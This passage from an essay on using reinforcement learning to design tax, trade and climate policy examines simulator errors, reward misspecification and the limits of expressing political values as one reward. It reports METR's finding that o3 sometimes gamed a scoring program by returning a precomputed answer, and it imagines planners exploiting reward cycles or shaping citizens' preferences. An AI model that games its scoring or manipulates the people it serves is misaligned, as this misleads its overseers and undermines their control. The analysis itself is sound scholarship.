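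It is unclear whether the 2025 version corrects the accounts. The auditors' involvement gives some reason to expect a correction, but neither the abstract nor Rawat's summary mentions one. Repeating the audit's first test on the new code would show whether the accounts were corrected. The finding that clubs sustain themselves depends on that correction, because a tariff that doesn't hurt outsiders gives them no reason to join.

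Poorer regions could do badly even if the tariffs worked. In 40 simulations of the version with breakable promises, regions with carbon-intensive economies paid much more to cut emissions (a correlation of 0.94), and regions with better technology tended to pay less (−0.4). A poor country that depends on coal might therefore have to choose between an expensive transition and a tariff on everything it exports. Wozny and colleagues warn that the tariff could become just a tax on the least developed countries unless the revenue pays for technology and aid. Rawat reports a similar caution from the 2025 authors. The 2023 simulator had no action for sharing money or technology, so agents could not have learned to do so.

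### Promises that countries can break

More recent simulations let countries break promises but penalize them when they do. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) trained agents to represent four identical countries that could make and break promises about methane.

Without a penalty for broken promises, the countries' combined reward was between −89.5 and −88.2 over three training runs, worse than the −87.1 they would have got by sharing the effort equally. A low penalty raised it to between −85.9 and −85.1, and a medium one stopped the countries from breaking any promises. With a high penalty, they avoided ambitious promises, and the combined reward in the worst run fell to −88.5.

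This result is plausible, and the researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. However, their simulation applies the penalty automatically, at no cost to the other countries. Real countries have to punish each other, often at some cost to themselves, so the simulation leaves out much of the problem that climate clubs are meant to solve.

In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead. All 12 regions receive the same two scores, one for global temperature and one for global output, so none has a reason to leave the emission cuts to others. The method produces a range of solutions with different trade-offs. The results can help governments see what they could achieve by cooperating, but can't show whether self-interested governments would cooperate.

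### Tariffs that maximise national income

Even with a perfect model of trade, no one can recommend a tariff without an objective. In *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used deep learning tools, but not RL, to calculate tariffs for six large economies and the rest of the world across 44 industries.

For any set of tariffs, their program works out the resulting prices, wages and trade. It then calculates how a small change in each of one economy's tariffs would affect that economy's real income, adjusts the tariffs to raise that income, and repeats. It does this for each economy in turn until none can gain by changing only its own tariffs. The calculation takes about five hours on a laptop.

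When each economy maximised its own real income, the average tariff was 42 per cent. It fell to 35 per cent when they could also subsidise their industries, because subsidies are a better way to support industries that become more productive as they grow. When a single planner maximised average real income across all the economies, tariffs were close to zero. The model of trade was the same each time, so the drop from 35 per cent to almost zero came from the change in objective.

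The simulator matters as much as the reward. In the 2023 version of RICE-N, a self-interested region does best by charging no tariffs, because tariffs lower its own reward and don't affect any other region's. The two models would therefore support opposite tariff policies for a government seeking to benefit its own people.

Real governments seem to give some weight to foreigners' welfare. Adao, Becko and colleagues (2026), in *A World Trading System For Whom?*, infer from actual tariffs that countries on average value a transfer to foreigners 25 per cent less than one to their own residents. Suppose a tariff would gain a country $10 billion and cost foreigners $15 billion. An agent rewarded only for national income would impose it. If the reward also counted foreigners' losses at 75 per cent, the tariff would score 10 − 11.25 = −1.25, and the agent would reject it.

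Inferring values from behaviour has the same weakness here as it did for the governors in the COVID-19 simulation. A country may keep its tariffs low because of a treaty or a powerful lobby while caring little about foreigners. National income also doesn't show how trade affects different groups within a country. Ossa and Redding point out that trade creates winners and losers across industries, regions and households.

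### Goodhart's law and more capable agents

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Examples include the barely trained entries in the RICE-N competition and the high earners in the AI Economist who cut their tax bills by moving income between years.

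In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), language models negotiate tariffs and shares of trade for six simulated countries. A high rate of agreement didn't guarantee a good economic result. One agent reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but ended with an economic score of 57.1, compared with 68.8 for an agent that learned from how its earlier deals had turned out. A deal can fail because the exporter can't produce enough, or it can solve one shortage and make inflation worse. An agent trained to maximise agreements would have no reason to avoid such deals. The economic score is also only a proxy, and *TradeWar* describes it as "neither an estimate of welfare nor policy advice".

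*Reward misspecification* means that the reward differs from what the designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how this affects agents of different abilities. One of their experiments simulated an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day, the agent could tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules.

The researchers defined a true reward that balanced public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions. They trained agents on a proxy that left out the political cost. Agents with larger neural networks did better on the proxy, but above a certain size their true reward dropped sharply. These agents had learned to impose restrictions early, while hospitals still had few seriously ill patients. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules when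 the public could see little reason for them, which has a high political cost.

A different proxy, which included all three costs but underweighted health, didn't cause a drop like this. Across four simulators and nine proxies, the researchers found five cases in which more capable agents got a lower true reward, and in four of those the change was sudden. A government could therefore test a small agent, find nothing wrong, and get a very different result after upgrading it.

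The larger agents in the epidemic may not have done anything wrong. Many epidemiologists would recommend acting early, and the trained governors in Trott and colleagues' COVID-19 simulation did much the same. Early restrictions counted as a success in that simulation but as a failure in Pan and colleagues' experiment, because only Pan and colleagues' true reward included political cost. Neither experiment can show how much political cost should matter.

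In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) tested a remedy in the same epidemic simulator. Agents that optimised the proxy freely again did badly on the true reward, worse than an ordinary reference strategy. When they were penalised for straying from the situations and actions that the reference strategy typically produces, the true reward no longer collapsed. This suggests that a government would be safer making modest changes to an existing rule than adopting one optimised from scratch, though it would also preserve much of what is wrong with the existing rule.

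More capable AI systems can also exploit the scoring process. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes did this when asked to make a program run faster. In one case, it found the correct answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned that instead of computing it. A tax planner inside a closed simulator has fewer opportunities to do this, but a planner with access to real records might be able to raise its score by changing how officials measure income.

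### Can language models stand in for citizens?

The simulated people can also be unrealistic. In the AI Economist, their utility depends only on coins and labour, so projects such as the LLM Economist use language models in the hope of more realistic behaviour.

Some evidence supports this. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that the remaining problems can be addressed and that such simulations are already useful for pilot studies.

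A tax planner needs a prediction of what people will do under a tax that doesn't exist yet, which is hard to provide. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that playing a role convincingly is poor evidence of making decisions as a real person would. Many different decision rules can produce equally plausible speech. A model playing a self-employed plumber might complain convincingly about a 45 per cent tax rate, then cut her hours by 2 per cent or by 20, and the tax revenue depends on the size of that cut.

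Li and Tao add that models tend to fill gaps in a character's description with stereotypes, and that small changes in wording can change how the models behave. If rewriting the plumber's biography changes which tax schedule scores best, the planner has partly optimised for the biography. Training models on real people's behaviour improves the imitation, but the Lucas critique still applies because the models may generalise poorly to conditions a new policy creates.

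Institutions also shape behaviour. Li and Tao mention the probability of an audit as something a government might change, but a simulation made up only of conversations has no tax inspectors. Its designers would have to write the change into the prompt as an instruction, and the result would depend on how the model responds to it. Li and Tao also criticise researchers for often checking these simulations by presenting a few convincing transcripts, without measuring how much the results vary between runs.

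Real citizens, such as taxpayers with good accountants, may also try to outwit the model. Rawat cites a 2025 survey by Tacchetti and colleagues, which warns that models built by imitating people aren't robust to adversaries who expect to be modelled and act strategically.

### If all models are wrong, why single out these?

Defenders of these methods can cite the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Treasuries and central banks already use models that leave out a great deal, and a minister who ignores them has to rely on unwritten assumptions that outsiders can't inspect. RICE-N gives this defence some support, because its code was public and outsiders found the tariff error within a year and explained exactly where it was.

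The reply works better for consulting a model than for optimising against one. Suppose a thousand tax schedules are equally good, and the simulator's score for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. An official who picks a schedule for other reasons and then checks its score will, on average, get an accurate estimate. An optimiser picks the schedule with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest overestimate. Its predicted gain will average about 16 per cent, when the true gain is zero. With only ten schedules to choose from, the false gain would average about 8 per cent. Searching more schedules therefore makes the prediction worse, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

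Real errors are less random than this, and similar schedules probably have similar errors, so the size of the effect will vary. Systematic errors can be worse. An analyst who saw a model recommend ending world trade would suspect that the model was broken, but an RL agent in RICE-N would learn to stop exporting because that earns it more reward.

Researchers can reduce the danger by testing a rule in models other than the one that produced it, as Hinterlang and Tänzer did with their interest-rate rules. This helps if the models don't have the same mistake.

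Renting and colleagues found the tariff error by checking whether a heavy tariff from every other region hurt the targeted region, as economists already expected it should. A finance ministry could demand a set of such checks before trusting any simulator. The checks would be less useful for judging surprising results, such as the AI Economist's high tax rates on middle incomes, because nobody knows in advance whether those results are discoveries or mistakes.

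## Can competing political values be written as one number?

Even an error-free simulator needs a reward, and people in a tax debate hold conflicting values. Prosperity, equality, liberty and desert can each support a different tax schedule. People who doubt that one number can represent all these values may mean that no formula could express them, that people could never agree on a formula, or that a formula would distort the values even if everyone accepted it.

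A single number can express almost any consistent set of priorities, as long as it can depend on everything that has happened so far. The complaint that it can't express competing values is therefore the weakest of these complaints. Disagreement and distortion are harder to deal with.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. RL researchers call this the *reward hypothesis*. If it were always true, every political goal would have a reward function, and designers would only have to find it.

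Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of events) and between gambles on histories. They prove that a matching reward exists if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions. Each of them rules out something that people care about in politics:

| Condition | Meaning | What can break it |
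|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Values that people can't rank |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Majority votes that go in circles |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | A preference for fair lotteries |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute rights |
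| Temporal indifference | Putting the same event before two futures doesn't change which is better | Equal treatment, promises |

When preferences meet all five, the value of a history follows a simple rule:

value of (event, then the rest) = reward for the event + discount factor × value of the rest

On completeness, Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on virtues that may be incomparable, such as justice and mercy. Being unable to rank two things is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a minister can't decide between a rule that protects a minority language and one that raises incomes by 2 per cent. If the two were equally good, increasing the income gain to 2.1 per cent would settle the choice. If the minister still can't decide, the options weren't equal, and no pair of scores describes them correctly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024)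 concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without this kind of incomparability.

Governments have to choose between such values, so they do compare them in any single decision. But it isn't necessarily a mistake for a government to choose the language this year and the income next year, whereas a planner with a fixed reward applies the same exchange rate between them every time.

Continuity rules out values that no benefit can outweigh. Nearly all of the many people who say that human life is such a value accept a tiny risk of death in exchange for being allowed to drive. Continuity is therefore more plausible than it first sounds, though few people would accept even a small chance of slavery in return for higher growth.

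Independence conflicts with a common view about fairness. Suppose a council has one flat and two equally needy families. The council doesn't mind which family gets the flat, but drawing lots seems fairer than picking one. The economist Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that independence rules out preferring the draw, because a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either. A designer can avoid the conflict by treating "got the flat after a fair draw" as a different outcome from "got the flat", and can accommodate equal treatment in the same way.

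### Equal treatment and the sum of rewards

RL designers normally use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. A version of their proof applies to equal treatment.

A government must give each of two districts rule a or rule b. Either rule will do, but both districts must get the same one. Let r₁ be the reward for the choice in the first district and r₂ the reward for the choice in the second. If the two acceptable outcomes both achieve the maximum score, M, then

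r₁(a) + r₂(a) = M

r₁(b) + r₂(b) = M

Now add up the scores of the two unequal outcomes, (a, b) and (b, a):

[r₁(a) + r₂(b)] + [r₁(b) + r₂(a)] = 2M

These are the same four numbers in a different order, so their total must be 2M. Neither unequal outcome can score more than the maximum, M, so each must score exactly M. The planner therefore has no reason to avoid treating the districts unequally.

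Letting (a, a) and (b, b) have different scores doesn't help. For both to score higher than both unequal outcomes, their combined score would have to exceed that of the unequal outcomes, but the two totals are always the same. Discounting the second district's reward doesn't help either, since that only replaces r₂ with a smaller number.

Abel and colleagues tested how often such cases arise. They generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those behaviours the best. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. This happened more often when the acceptable behaviours were less alike. Equal treatment is an extreme case, because (a, a) and (b, b) have nothing in common except that each is uniform.

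The repair is to include past decisions in the state. If the state records which rule the first district got, the planner can receive a reward of 1 for giving the second district the same rule and 0 otherwise. Both equal outcomes then score 1 and both unequal ones score 0. Bowling and colleagues show that the same kind of repair works for any preferences that meet every condition except temporal indifference, as long as the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for each event is the value of the history including that event minus the value of the history before it.

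The AI Economist also avoids the problem, because its score compares all the citizens' incomes at once. Its designers required the planner to give everyone the same tax schedule, which secures that form of equal treatment without including it in the reward.

This repair requires the planner to remember past decisions. Giving every district the same rule requires remembering only one earlier decision, but treating like cases alike requires remembering what each case was like and how it was decided. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have about a million possible histories, and thirty have about a billion. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

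Someone also has to know which parts of the past matter. A region's claim may rest on a promise from a previous government, or on land that the state took a century ago. A formula can include these facts only if a designer thought to record them.

### Arrow's theorem and disagreement

Even if a formula could express each person's values, people would still have to agree on one formula for everybody. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that can seem to prove this impossible.

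Arrow studied methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. He wanted a method that would produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever people's individual rankings were, and would also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the social ranking puts X above Y.
- The social ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two options.
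- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become society's preferences.

He proved that no method can do all of this. Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equally large parties rank three tax plans as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every plan loses to another.

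However, Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use people's rankings alone. A planner's reward usually combines utilities, which also measure how much better one plan is than another for each person, on a scale shared by everyone. Amartya Sen showed that comparing utilities between people offers a way out of Arrow's result. For example, adding up utilities gives a consistent ranking with no dictator.

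The difficulty is then deciding who makes the comparisons. The AI Economist gives every citizen the same utility function, so 100 coins are worth the same to each of them. It therefore can't represent a citizen who needs expensive care to live as well as her neighbours. The formula avoids Arrow's problem because its designers have already decided how to compare citizens' welfare, which a real electorate would argue about.

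The theorem also doesn't show that any particular group will fail to agree. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if people disagree only about how high one tax rate should be and each person prefers rates closer to their own ideal, but it isn't guaranteed to do so when they have to set rates for seven brackets at once.

The theorem applies to any method of combining rankings, including a parliamentary vote, so it is not a reason to prefer parliaments to planners. Parliaments do have more room to leave questions unsettled, because they can pass one bill without ranking every possible state of the country, and repeal it later. A reward function has to score every outcome the simulator can produce, including those nobody has discussed.

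### A tax on height

Economists have studied the implications of social welfare functions for decades, and some of the results are hard to accept. In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) used data on height and wages to work out what the standard utilitarian approach to taxation implies. If two people each earn $50,000 and one is tall and the other short, they estimate that the tall one's tax bill should be $4,500 higher.

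The government would like to tax people's ability to earn, but it can see only what they earn, and taxing earnings discourages work. Tall people earn more on average, so height is a clue to earning ability, and nobody can become shorter to avoid a tax on height.

Suppose every tall person earns $60,000, every short person earns $50,000, and utility is the logarithm of income. Moving $1,000 from a tall person to a short one lowers the tall person's utility by about 0.017 and raises the short person's by about 0.020. Total utility rises, and both still keep as much of the next dollar they earn as before.

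Mankiw and Weinzierl offer two ways to read the result. Perhaps governments should tax more of the personal traits that go with high wages. Or, if people reject a height tax, the utilitarian approach must leave out part of what they mean by a just distribution.

Most people would say that height has nothing to do with what someone owes. A utilitarian could reply that a height tax only seems absurd because it is unfamiliar, and that governments already adjust taxes and benefits for age and disability. But age and disability affect what people need, whereas height matters here only as a statistical clue.

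Because height predicts wages, a planner that could observe it would raise its score by taxing tall and short people differently. The designer could forbid this, but that would be a moral judgement that the formula doesn't contain, and the designer would have to make a similar judgement about accent, birth order, childhood address and anything else that predicts wages.

### Weights for fairness

Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, tried to keep the mathematics of optimal taxation while changing the values in it. The utilitarian approach weights an extra dollar by how much utility it would give the person who receives it. Saez and Stantcheva instead let the government choose the weights according to what it considers fair. A small reform that leaves revenue unchanged is an improvement if the weighted gains are larger than the weighted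 losses.

The new weights can be used in existing tax formulas, including the one Saez published in 2001. Saez and Stantcheva argue that suitable weights can represent libertarianism, equality of opportunity or poverty relief. A libertarian government, for example, could give more weight to people who pay more tax.

This looks like an ideal way to give a planner richer values, but Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, showed that such weights can contradict themselves. His example has three equally large regions whose people are identical. In a version with round numbers, someone who pays no tax on extra earnings chooses to earn 100 coins, and the effort feels like losing 50. The government compares two plans:

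| | Tax per person, East | Tax per person, Interior | Tax per person, West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The 50 coins are a fixed charge, so people who pay it still earn 100 and have a utility of 100 − 50 − 50 = 0. Those who pay nothing face a 100 per cent tax rate, so they don't work and also have a utility of 0. People in the West pay a fixed 25 coins and have a utility of 25. Both plans raise the same revenue and each person is equally well off under both, so the weights give no reason to prefer one.

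Now suppose one coin moves from each person in the West to each person in the East. Libertarian weights count this transfer as an improvement under plan 1, where people in the East pay more tax than people in the West, and as a change for the worse under plan 2, where they pay less. But after the transfer, each person is still as well off under one plan as under the other, so plan 1 with the transfer is equal to plan 2 with the transfer. Plan 1 with the transfer is therefore worse than plan 2, which is equal to plan 1. This makes plan 1 with the transfer both better and worse than plan 1.

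A planner rewarded with these weighted gains could exploit the contradiction by making the transfer under plan 1, switching to plan 2, undoing the transfer and switching back. Each cycle would earn a positive reward but return the country to its original state.

Sher proves that cycles like this are possible whenever the weights aren't essentially utilitarian. Weights that avoid cycles can depend on who people are and how well off they are after accounting for the effort of their work, but not separately on something like the tax they have paid. The proof assumes a simple form of utility, though Sher expects the result to hold more widely.

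Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method has no overall objective. Sher's cycles can occur even among very small reforms, so limiting a government to small reforms doesn't necessarily remove the need for one. An RL planner needs an overall objective for its score to mean anything.

### Should a unanimous preference always win?

A designer could instead add fairness to the score as something good in itself. The score would then violate the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published a proof in 2001 that this is true of any method of assessing policies that isn't *welfarist*, their term for methods that look only at how well off each individual is.

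Suppose a score adds up the utilities of four citizens and gives a bonus of 5 to a fair outcome. If each citizen is equally well off in a fair outcome and an unfair one, the fair outcome scores 5 more. If every citizen then gains one unit of utility in the unfair outcome, all four prefer it, but its score rises by only 4, so the fair outcome still scores higher. The general proof works the same way. If a method ranks one outcome above another that is equally good for everybody, a small enough gain for everyone in the lower-ranked outcome won't change the ranking.

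This objection is serious because if everyone would be better off without a fairness requirement, it's hard to say who benefits from insisting on it.

One answer is to give up the Pareto principle. Sen drew that conclusion from similar arguments in the 1970s, and Sher agrees that taking rights seriously may mean sacrificing some of what people prefer. He adds that an economist who finds this unacceptable is doing moral philosophy and has to defend the principle as a philosopher would.

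Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang replied in 2003 that Kaplow and Shavell had claimed too much, because the Pareto principle applies only when nobody disagrees. When some people gain and others lose, as with nearly every real tax change, ideas of fairness can still affect whose gains count for more. But as Sher points out, fairness can't count in its own right, because it can't affect the choice between two policies that leave each person equally well off.

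Applying the principle to a planner raises another problem, because "everyone prefers it" means something different in a simulator, where people care only about what the designer included. If reading private messages let the AI Economist's planner give each citizen one more coin, every simulated citizen would be better off, but many real people would refuse. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of a person's well-being, so even someone who accepts their argument has reason to distrust unanimity among citizens who care only about coins and labour.

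Sher's own suggestion is a score with two parts:

score = α × total utility − (1 − α) × total moral cost of taxing people

The second part measures how bad it is to take money that people are entitled to, whether or not they miss it. Because the result is one overall score, it can't produce cycles. But it sometimes violates the Pareto principle, and it isn't equivalent to any set of weights on people's gains and losses.

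Competing values can be written as one number, at least if their holders accept a trade-off. Someone has to choose α and decide how fast the moral cost rises with the tax. The formula includes the view of a libertarian who thinks taxation is simply wrong, but only as a cost that enough utility can outweigh.

### Limits, priorities and menus

RL researchers have developed alternatives to a single weighted score. The differences between them are easiest to see in one example. Suppose a city must choose between three rules for redeveloping land:

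| Rule | Income gained | Families who lose their homes |
|---|---|---|
| X | $100 million | 20 |
| Y | $60 million | 0 |
| Z | $70 million | 10 |

The ordinary method is to subtract a penalty for each lost home. If the penalty is below $2 million, X wins, and if it is above $2 million, Y wins. Z never wins. Even at exactly $2 million, where X and Y tie at 60, Z scores only 50. Yet neither X nor Y is better than Z on both measures, and a council might well choose Z as a compromise.

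A *constraint* sets a limit on an outcome instead of trading it off against others. If the city maximises income but allows at most ten families to lose their homes, it gets Z. Laws often work this way, using rights and budgets to limit what a government may do.

However, constrained RL usually applies the limit to the average result, which creates a loophole. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives an average of $80 million and ten lost homes, so it meets the limit and beats Z, even though there is a 50% chance that 20 families lose their homes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the best solution to a constrained problem may have to be random like this, and may also depend on where the system starts.

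Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages also violate independence and continuity. In the example, Y is preferable to X because X breaks the limit. But an even chance of X or Y meets the limit and earns more than Y alone, so this mixture is preferable to Y. This violates independence, which would require Y to be preferable to the mixture.

Extra scores with limits can express goals that a single sum of rewards can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can pick out any set of trained policies that don't randomise. For the two districts, the extra score can be a tally that rises by 1 if the first district gets rule a, falls by 1 if the second does, and has to end at zero. It ends at zero only when both districts get the same rule. But a coin toss between the two unequal outcomes would also pass, because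 the tally would be zero on average, so a legislature would have to say that the limit applies every time.

With constraints, people choose what to limit and where to set the limit. A small change in the limit can have a large effect. In the earlier four-citizen country, raising the minimum acceptable income from 9 to 10 would switch the choice from rule B to rule A and halve total income.

A *priority ordering* compares options on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break ties. If homes come first, the city gets Y. Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if someone considers one outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any extra chance of it, representing their preferences takes two numbers in order of priority, rather than one. Under a condition similar to ordinary discounting, such an ordering always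 has a best solution that doesn't randomise and works from every starting point, which constraints don't guarantee.

These orderings are extreme. A rule that reduced the expected number of lost homes by one in a million would beat another that raised income by $1 billion. A simulator's estimates of lost homes are almost never exactly equal for two rules, so in practice income might never count. Some methods allow a little slack on the first goal before moving to the second, but someone has to choose how much. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that priority orderings suit only goals that people can't trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. They also point out that one number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In the city, any penalty above $2 million has the same effect as putting homes first.

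*Multi-objective RL* leaves the decision until later. It keeps the scores separate and produces a menu of options, leaving out any that another option beats on every score. In their climate simulation, Biswas and colleagues trained agents with 100 different weightings of global temperature and global output, and ended up with 22 solutions. They don't recommend one, and present the menu for policymakers to deliberate over.

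Of the technical alternatives, this one leaves the most for people to decide, because they can see what each option gives up before they choose. But the menu still depends on earlier choices. A search that uses weighted sums can miss compromises like Z, which no weighting selects. Biswas and colleagues also picked three solutions to examine closely, which they labelled "climate", "economic" and "compromise". Their climate solution is slightly warmer than the coolest on the menu, and they preferred it because it gains a lot of output, which is itself a judgement about how to trade warming against output. Under the "compromise" solution, warming reaches about 3.5°C by 2300.

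Equity wasn't one of the two scores, but the researchers measured it afterwards. They found that emissions were shared less equally between regions under the climate solution than under the compromise, possibly because developing countries had to hold back their growth. They conclude that designing fair policies would need a separate score for equity. A negotiator from a poor country could search all 22 options for the fairest way to reach a given temperature, but the agents had never been trained to find it.

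## What is lost even if the optimisation works as intended?

Suppose a government has solved these problems. Its simulator is accurate, its citizens agree on a goal, the formula expresses that goal correctly, and the trained agent maximises it well. Most criticism of AI in government wouldn't apply here, because it concerns systems that discriminate, leak data or fail in some other way. Mökander and Schroeder argue that such a tax system could still do harm because it worked so well.

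### A state that experiments on its taxpayers

Mökander and Schroeder imagine a country with a broad consensus on reducing economic inequality. Policymakers give an RL system control over the tax rules and a measure of inequality to minimise. The system changes real people's taxes, observes how they respond and revises the taxes. It never settles on a final tax schedule, because the economy and people's behaviour keep changing. Mökander and Schroeder don't recommend this, and they call such a consensus highly unlikely. The system would also need every financial transaction to be digital and linked to a national database, which even Sweden doesn't have.

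If the state learned from the population it governs, it wouldn't have to guess whether results from a simulator carry over to real people. But it would have to tax some people in ways it doesn't yet know to be good.

The experiments would need roughly thousands of people at each tax rate. Suppose the state wants to measure the effect of raising a marginal rate from 40 to 42 per cent. People then keep $58 of each extra $100 instead of $60, a fall of 3.3 per cent. If their elasticity is 0.4, their incomes fall by about 1.3 per cent. But incomes also vary for other reasons, say with a standard deviation of 30 per cent a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the state would need about 8,000 people at each rate. Someone with $50,000 of income in that bracket would pay $1,000 more if randomly assigned the higher rate. The state could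 instead change everybody's rate at once, but then it would struggle to tell the effect of the tax from the effect of a recession.

Mökander and Schroeder see the use of RL to set policy as the latest stage of what the sociologist Max Weber called *rationalisation*, the long process in which calculation and impersonal rules replace tradition, personal rule and emotion. Medieval towns and villages owed customary quotas that local nobles collected, whereas modern states tax people by explicit rules. An RL system would calculate the rules too. The core of rationalisation is *instrumental rationality*, which means choosing the most calculable and efficient way to reach a given end, as when someone pays her taxes because the fine for evasion is larger. Weber contrasted this with *value rationality*, in which people do something because they believe it is right, whatever it achieves, as when someone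 pays because she thinks she owes it to others.

Weber thought bureaucracy brought equal treatment and efficiency but feared it would become an "iron cage" that left little room for individual autonomy. Mökander and Schroeder are less gloomy, since a well-run bureaucracy can also leave people freer in their private lives. They still think three things would be lost under an optimised tax system.

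### Competing values

The argument that optimisation excludes other political values goes roughly like this:

1. Citizens hold several political values, such as equality and liberty, which can conflict.
2. A system that maximises one goal gives no weight to other values unless someone has written them into the goal or the constraints.
3. Therefore, when values conflict, the system will sacrifice the others for any gain in its goal, however small.

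Mökander and Schroeder support the first premise by quoting the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote in 1988 that "both liberty and equality are among the primary goals pursued by human beings", but that total equality requires restraints on liberty. They also draw on the philosopher John Charvet, who argued that the two values depend on each other even as they conflict. On his view, valuing people equally means valuing them as individuals who choose their own ends, so a state that overrides their choices to make them equal undermines part of its reason for seeking equality.

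Agreeing to reduce inequality does not commit citizens to reducing it no matter what they must give up. A voter who supports the goal could still object to a heavy tax on second jobs, even if the system found that it narrowed the income gap slightly.

Designers could add liberty to the formula, at least where people accept a trade-off between liberty and equality. This argument is therefore a strong objection to the narrow rewards in existing research, but a weaker one to optimisation in general. A problem may remain even with liberty included. Suppose one tax scores +3 for equality and −2 for liberty, while another scores +1 for equality and leaves liberty alone. Both total +1. If Berlin is right, the first tax involves a real loss that the second doesn't, and officials who see only the total wouldn't know about it.

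### Citizens' obligations to each other

The argument about obligation is more Kantian:

1. Citizens see taxes as a contribution to society or to one another.
2. The system treats each taxpayer as a source of revenue and information, to use in whatever way best reduces inequality.
3. People who owe each other something as equals shouldn't treat each other merely as means.
4. Therefore the system overrides the sense of obligation that taxpaying used to express.

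Attitudes to tax depend on how the system works. Mökander and Schroeder cite research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma, who found that people tend to trust institutions and obey laws more where rules are clear and consistently applied. Swedish taxes are simple, and anyone can find out what other people pay. Americans dislike paying taxes partly because they suspect that exemptions give everyone else a better deal. An automated system with few exemptions could reduce that suspicion, but one that experimented by taxing people differently would bring it back, because some people might in fact be getting a better deal.

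The weak point in this argument is the step from how the state treats taxpayers to how they feel about each other. Governments already use statistics about how people respond to taxes, and many citizens still think of tax as a duty. Mökander and Schroeder also admit that the system would treat people as a means to an end in only one part of their lives.

The argument is stronger if the system can set different taxes for different groups. With the values used earlier (G = 0.4 and α = 2), Saez's formula gives a marginal rate of 60 per cent for a group with an elasticity of 0.2, and 27 per cent for a group with the same incomes but an elasticity of 0.8. People who would keep working whatever the tax, perhaps because they feel they ought to, would pay more than twice the rate of those who would cut their hours. Once people knew this, that sense of duty probably wouldn't last long.

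### Preferences that the system helps to create

The third loss concerns self-determination:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if their own judgement sets the ends that the government pursues.
2. A system that learns from real taxpayers can raise its score by changing what they want.
3. If it does, the system partly determines the ends as well as the means.
4. Therefore the citizens no longer fully govern themselves.

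Mökander and Schroeder point out that science is supposed to supply means and leave the ends to people. They imagine their system aligning citizens' behaviour and preferences with the tax policy, and mention evidence that voters often support taxes that go against their own interests.

A system designed only to lower inequality could learn to wear down resistance to taxes without being programmed to. Suppose people hide income when a tax rises far above what they are used to, but adjust to small increases. A system that tried both approaches would find that ten yearly rises of two percentage points lose less revenue than a sudden jump from 30 to 50 per cent, and so would learn to raise the tax gradually.

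Schools, advertisements, election campaigns and ordinary tobacco taxes also shape what people want. If all such influence destroyed self-determination, nobody would ever have had any. The special problem here is that the system helps to produce the public support that authorises it. If 70 per cent of voters still favoured the goal after a decade, it would be hard to know how much of that support the system had produced. A minister who campaigns for a tax also tries to change people's minds, but opponents can hear the campaign and answer it.

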